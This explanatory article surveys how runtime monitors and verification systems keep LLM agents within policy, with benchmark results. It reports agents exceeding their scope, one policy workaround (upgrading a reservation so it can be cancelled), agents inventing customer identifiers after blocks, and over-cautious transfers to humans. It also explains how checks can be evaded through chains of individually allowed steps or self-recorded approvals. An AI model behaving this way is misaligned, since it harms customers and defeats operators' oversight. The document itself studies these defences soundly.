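The answers also depend on what each respondent regards as an agent's intended scope, and on what the company noticed. About 46% said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, so some of those who reported no out-of-scope action may have missed one. The survey doesn't break the impacts down by type or severity, and can't show whether an agent ignored an instruction, misunderstood it or never received one.

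A second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), similarly reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. It has a similar weakness, because Zenity, which commissioned it, also sells security for AI agents.

How companies say they handle overstepping may be more informative than how many have seen it. In a survey reported by The Paypers, 38% of respondents said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically.

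## Enforcing a boundary and verifying that it holds

A harness can block out-of-scope actions automatically only if the boundary is written as a rule that software can run. The same rule has much less effect as a sentence in the prompt. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, where an agent that examines an object before picking out the thermometer can end the episode immediately. When the prompt included rules against such actions, agents broke a rule in 70% of episodes, the same share as without the rules. When the harness removed the forbidden actions from the agent's choices, violations fell to 0% and the average score rose by about ten points. The higher score is better evidence that enforcement helped than the 0%, because the same program blocked violations and counted them.

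Existing systems check each tool call before it runs, restrict what the model can write, or prove a plan correct before the agent carries it out.

### Shielding

In machine learning, the approach goes back to *shielding*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 for *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Such a program normally has to try a bad action to learn that it is bad. A shield is a separate program that prevents this, either by offering the learner only safe actions or by replacing its unsafe choices with safe ones. An algorithm builds the shield before training, using a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment.

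Like a supervisor in control theory, a shield also rules out actions after which the environment could force a violation. Monitors for language-model agents usually check fewer steps ahead. Dantas and colleagues find that the monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### AGENT-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe AGENT-C, which intervenes before a tool call leaves the model. Developers write rules in a small language. The rule that the inbox agent needs approval for each deletion would look like this:

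`Before(delete(message = m1), True, approve(message = m2), m1 == m2)`

"True" means that the rule covers every deletion. AGENT-C translates the rule into first-order logic. If $T_t$ is the tool that the agent calls at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the message concerned, the result is

$$\forall t:\ T_t=\text{delete}\ \Rightarrow\ \exists t'<t:\ T_{t'}=\text{approve}\ \wedge\ m_{t'}=m_t.$$

Each tool call then goes through these steps:

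1. The model writes a call, such as "delete message 12".
2. AGENT-C looks up any current data that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and turns the trace into a formula too.
4. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule.
5. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise AGENT-C discards the call and has the model write another.
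6. After a fixed number of failures, AGENT-C puts an error message in the context, and the agent continues from there.

With an open model, AGENT-C can return to the point where the call began and steer the model away from repeating it. This requires token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal, so with those models AGENT-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with the open model Qwen3-8B, both methods enforced the rules completely, but the first method needed up to 54% fewer output tokens and completed more tasks.

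Step 4 requires only that an acceptable continuation exists, so under the rule "close every file you open", the agent can still open a file and never close it. If the agent stops before closing the file, AGENT-C marks the run as ending in error, and the proof that runs obey every rule doesn't cover those runs.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-Bench, in which a language model plays customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks) and the agent must follow a written policy. The table compares agents with and without AGENT-C.

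| Model and tasks | Followed the policy | Completed the task and followed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23% → 100% | 11% → 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 35% → 100% | 12% → 39% |

The AGENT-C paper also introduces 34 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the forbidden thing in 29% of the retail tasks without AGENT-C and in none of them with it.

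The 100% follows from the design, because AGENT-C never runs a call that breaks its rules. This result confirms that the program works, but not that the rules match the policy's intended meaning. The last column is more informative, but it excludes tasks that an agent completed by breaking the policy, so it can rise even if the agent completes no more tasks than before.

### Soteria

If an agent learns of a rule only when a tool call fails, it may already have done something it can't undo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan first, and tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before any tool runs.

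Every tool has a *contract*. Its *precondition* $P$ states what must be true of the inputs, and its *postcondition* $Q$ states what will be true afterwards. For a delete tool, $P$ might be that the message exists and $Q$ that it is in the trash. Policies are formulas over traces. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it:

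$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c':\text{NoFlown}:\quad c'\prec c\ \wedge\ \mathrm{id}(c')=\mathrm{id}(c)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{result}(c')=\text{true}.$$

Here $c'\prec c$ means the call $c'$ comes before $c$. Other formulas specify where a value must come from. For instance, the amount of a refund must come from a reservation the agent looked up, so the agent can't invent it.

The plan is a kind of flowchart, in which each arrow carries at most one action and may have a condition, its *guard*. Dafny, a tool for proving that programs are correct, checks every path. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be everything known at stage $s$ from the contracts and guards so far. Whenever the plan calls a tool $a$ with inputs $v$ under a guard $g$, Dafny has to prove

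$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\ \Rightarrow\ P_a(v),$$

so that no tool receives invalid inputs. At every stage with outgoing guards $g_1,\dots,g_n$, it also has to prove

$$\Sigma(s)\ \Rightarrow\ g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n,$$

so that the plan always has a next step. Finally, the policy formulas must hold at every point where the plan can end.

In one example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago. The plan never checks for completed flights, so Dafny rejects it. The model then receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. More plans pass when the model can build them from ready-made pieces for standard procedures. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with these pieces and 38 of 60 without them.

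Because the model may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks every call during the run. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan's remaining steps to find another way to continue. A stricter mode permits only the plan's next step, but then an agent that is about to cancel one reservation can't look up another when the customer asks.

The monitor contributed far more to safety than the proofs did. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, proving plans raised the share of runs without a violation from 54% to 56%, the ready-made pieces raised it to 58%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%.

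He and his colleagues tested the full system with four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task without breaking a rule. AgentSpec is a simpler system that checks calls against rules.

| Tasks | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Retail | 47% | 38% | 90% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 12% | 9% | 19% |

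These figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 51% and AgentSpec 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria also cost more on conversational tasks, because it makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus cost \$0.80 with Soteria and \$0.32 without enforcement.

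### AgentSpec

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For the inbox, a rule could be triggered by a delete request, check whether the owner has approved it, and block it if not. Each rule takes milliseconds to check. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world.

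AgentSpec did worse in other groups' tests. Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec followed the policy in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks, partly because the rules failed to enforce restrictions on cancelling flights. They add that AgentSpec's language can't refer to data that the tools hold, such as who owns an order. Zhao and colleagues used AgentSpec with rules written by a language model. The agent completed none of 100 shopping tasks and 34% of simulated household tasks, while a standard agent without a guard completed 85% of the household tasks.

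Developers of competing systems made all these comparisons and supplied the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the results may depend as much on those rules as on AgentSpec.

### What a guarantee depends on

A plan can break the boundary even if every step passes its check. Suppose the owner of the inbox has said that staff salaries must not leave the company. Her agent has the following plan.

| Step | Rule that the harness applies | Verdict |
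|---|---|---|
| Create a rule that forwards mail with the subject "Accounts" to the outside bookkeeper | Forwarding to the bookkeeper is allowed | pass |
| Read message 12, which lists the salaries | Reading is allowed | pass |
| Send the owner a summary of message 12 with the subject "Accounts" | Writing to the owner is allowed | pass |

The mail server then forwards the summary to the bookkeeper. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent, because each step could be a sensible way to help.

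An information-flow rule could prevent the leak by forbidding the agent to send anything drawn from message 12 to an address that forwards it outside. But to apply such a rule to a plan, Soteria would need a description of what forwarding does. If the contract for the forwarding tool specifies only that a forwarding rule now exists, Dafny may prove the plan safe even though it leaks the salaries.

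An agent without enforcement did something similar in He and colleagues' tests. When a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, the agent upgraded one to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, then cancelled both. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's monitor would have stopped this run because the agent never checked for completed flights. But an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and made that check would satisfy both cancellation formulas.

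Formulas can also miss part of the policy they are meant to express. The shop's policy in τ-Bench requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card in the customer's account. AGENT-C's formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would allow a refund to somebody else's card. He and colleagues corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. An operator may discover such a mistake only after the agent has acted on it.

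A guarantee also depends on accurate information about the tools and their data. AGENT-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a run, but an owner may be deleting mail from her phone while the agent works. Soteria compares each result with the tool's contract and stops the run if they don't match. This check can reveal a false contract, but only after the call has taken effect.

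Finally, the agent must have no way around the check. A command shell often provides one, and the record of approvals can too. For tasks that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called "action_confirmed", which records the consent in the trace. Since the agent itself calls this tool, it could mistakenly record an approval that the customer never gave, which would satisfy the rule. It would be safer for the harness to record the customer's own click.

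### What enforcement costs

Some monitors estimate risk instead of applying fixed rules. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that groups situations into a limited number of states and learns from earlier runs how often one state leads to another. If $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the probability $v(s)$ of eventually reaching an unsafe state satisfies

$$v(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,v(s')$$

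for every safe state $s$, with $v=1$ for unsafe states. The monitor can therefore warn of a danger before any rule is broken. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37%, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, and no study they reviewed compares this approach with strict blocking on the same tasks.

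Blocking had discouraging results in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as agents on τ-Bench. A verifier could reject an action and have the agent revise it. Dantas and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Agents that couldn't get past authentication made up customer identifiers. When the verifier blocked those, they made up more, until the task failed.

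Dantas and colleagues suggest an untested explanation. Models may have seen few refusals in training, so a blocked call puts them in an unfamiliar situation, where they make more mistakes that lead to even less familiar situations. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps could then grow like $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$.

This seems to contradict Kamath and colleagues, who found on the same benchmark that enforcement increased the number of tasks completed within the policy. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in *The Verifier Tax* and improved the most with AGENT-C. The type of check probably matters more. AGENT-C compares the customer's identity with the order's owner in the database, so an invented identifier doesn't get past the check, and its solver doesn't reject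 a valid call by misreading the policy.

Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy in plain English. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B's rate of completing retail tasks within the policy fell from 26% to 10%, but its rate on airline tasks stayed at 17%. A fallible judge can therefore greatly reduce the number of tasks completed within the policy, even in a study where exact rules did not. Exact rules can also prevent an agent from completing tasks if the rules are wrong. In an early experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model wrote rules from failed runs alone, and those rules wrongly blocked 61% of successful runs.

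The 5% figure also overstates how much blocking reduces task completion, since small models complete few of these tasks within the policy even without enforcement (11% to 12% for Qwen3-8B).

On this evidence, exact rules don't necessarily make an agent less useful when the policy is clear and the agent can find a permitted alternative. They may still reduce how much work it completes. Opus completed 30% of the file and document tasks without enforcement, counting those completed with violations, and 19% with Soteria. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for both the verifier tax and 100% conformance, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

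### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A harness can ask a person when its rules don't settle a case. The owner may know things that aren't in the rules, and she would probably object to the third step of the salary plan if the harness showed her where the summary would go. The rule "no deletion without approval" can still hold exactly, but how well it protects her mail then depends on how carefully she reads the requests. People in Yan's study approved many requests that went beyond the task.

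Many developers worry about *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests more readily as they pile up. There is little direct evidence of it for AI agents. Yan's participants who answered 18 questions showed no sign of fatigue, blocking slightly more of the extra actions than those who answered 10. But they spent only about two minutes on the task, and an owner who answers 18 requests every day for a year may behave differently. A better test would compare how people respond to the same doubtful request after five harmless ones and after five hundred.

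Agents can waste a person's attention by asking too often. Without enforcement, most of Opus's failures on the retail tasks came from excessive caution, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. In one case, it made 11 calls to gather everything it needed to exchange an item, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With a plan from Soteria that specified when to act, it completed the exchange itself.

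Other agents never ask for a person's approval. This is easier to detect in advance if developers have laid out the agent's steps as a fixed workflow. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that checks such workflows before they run. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% failed a policy requiring a person's approval.
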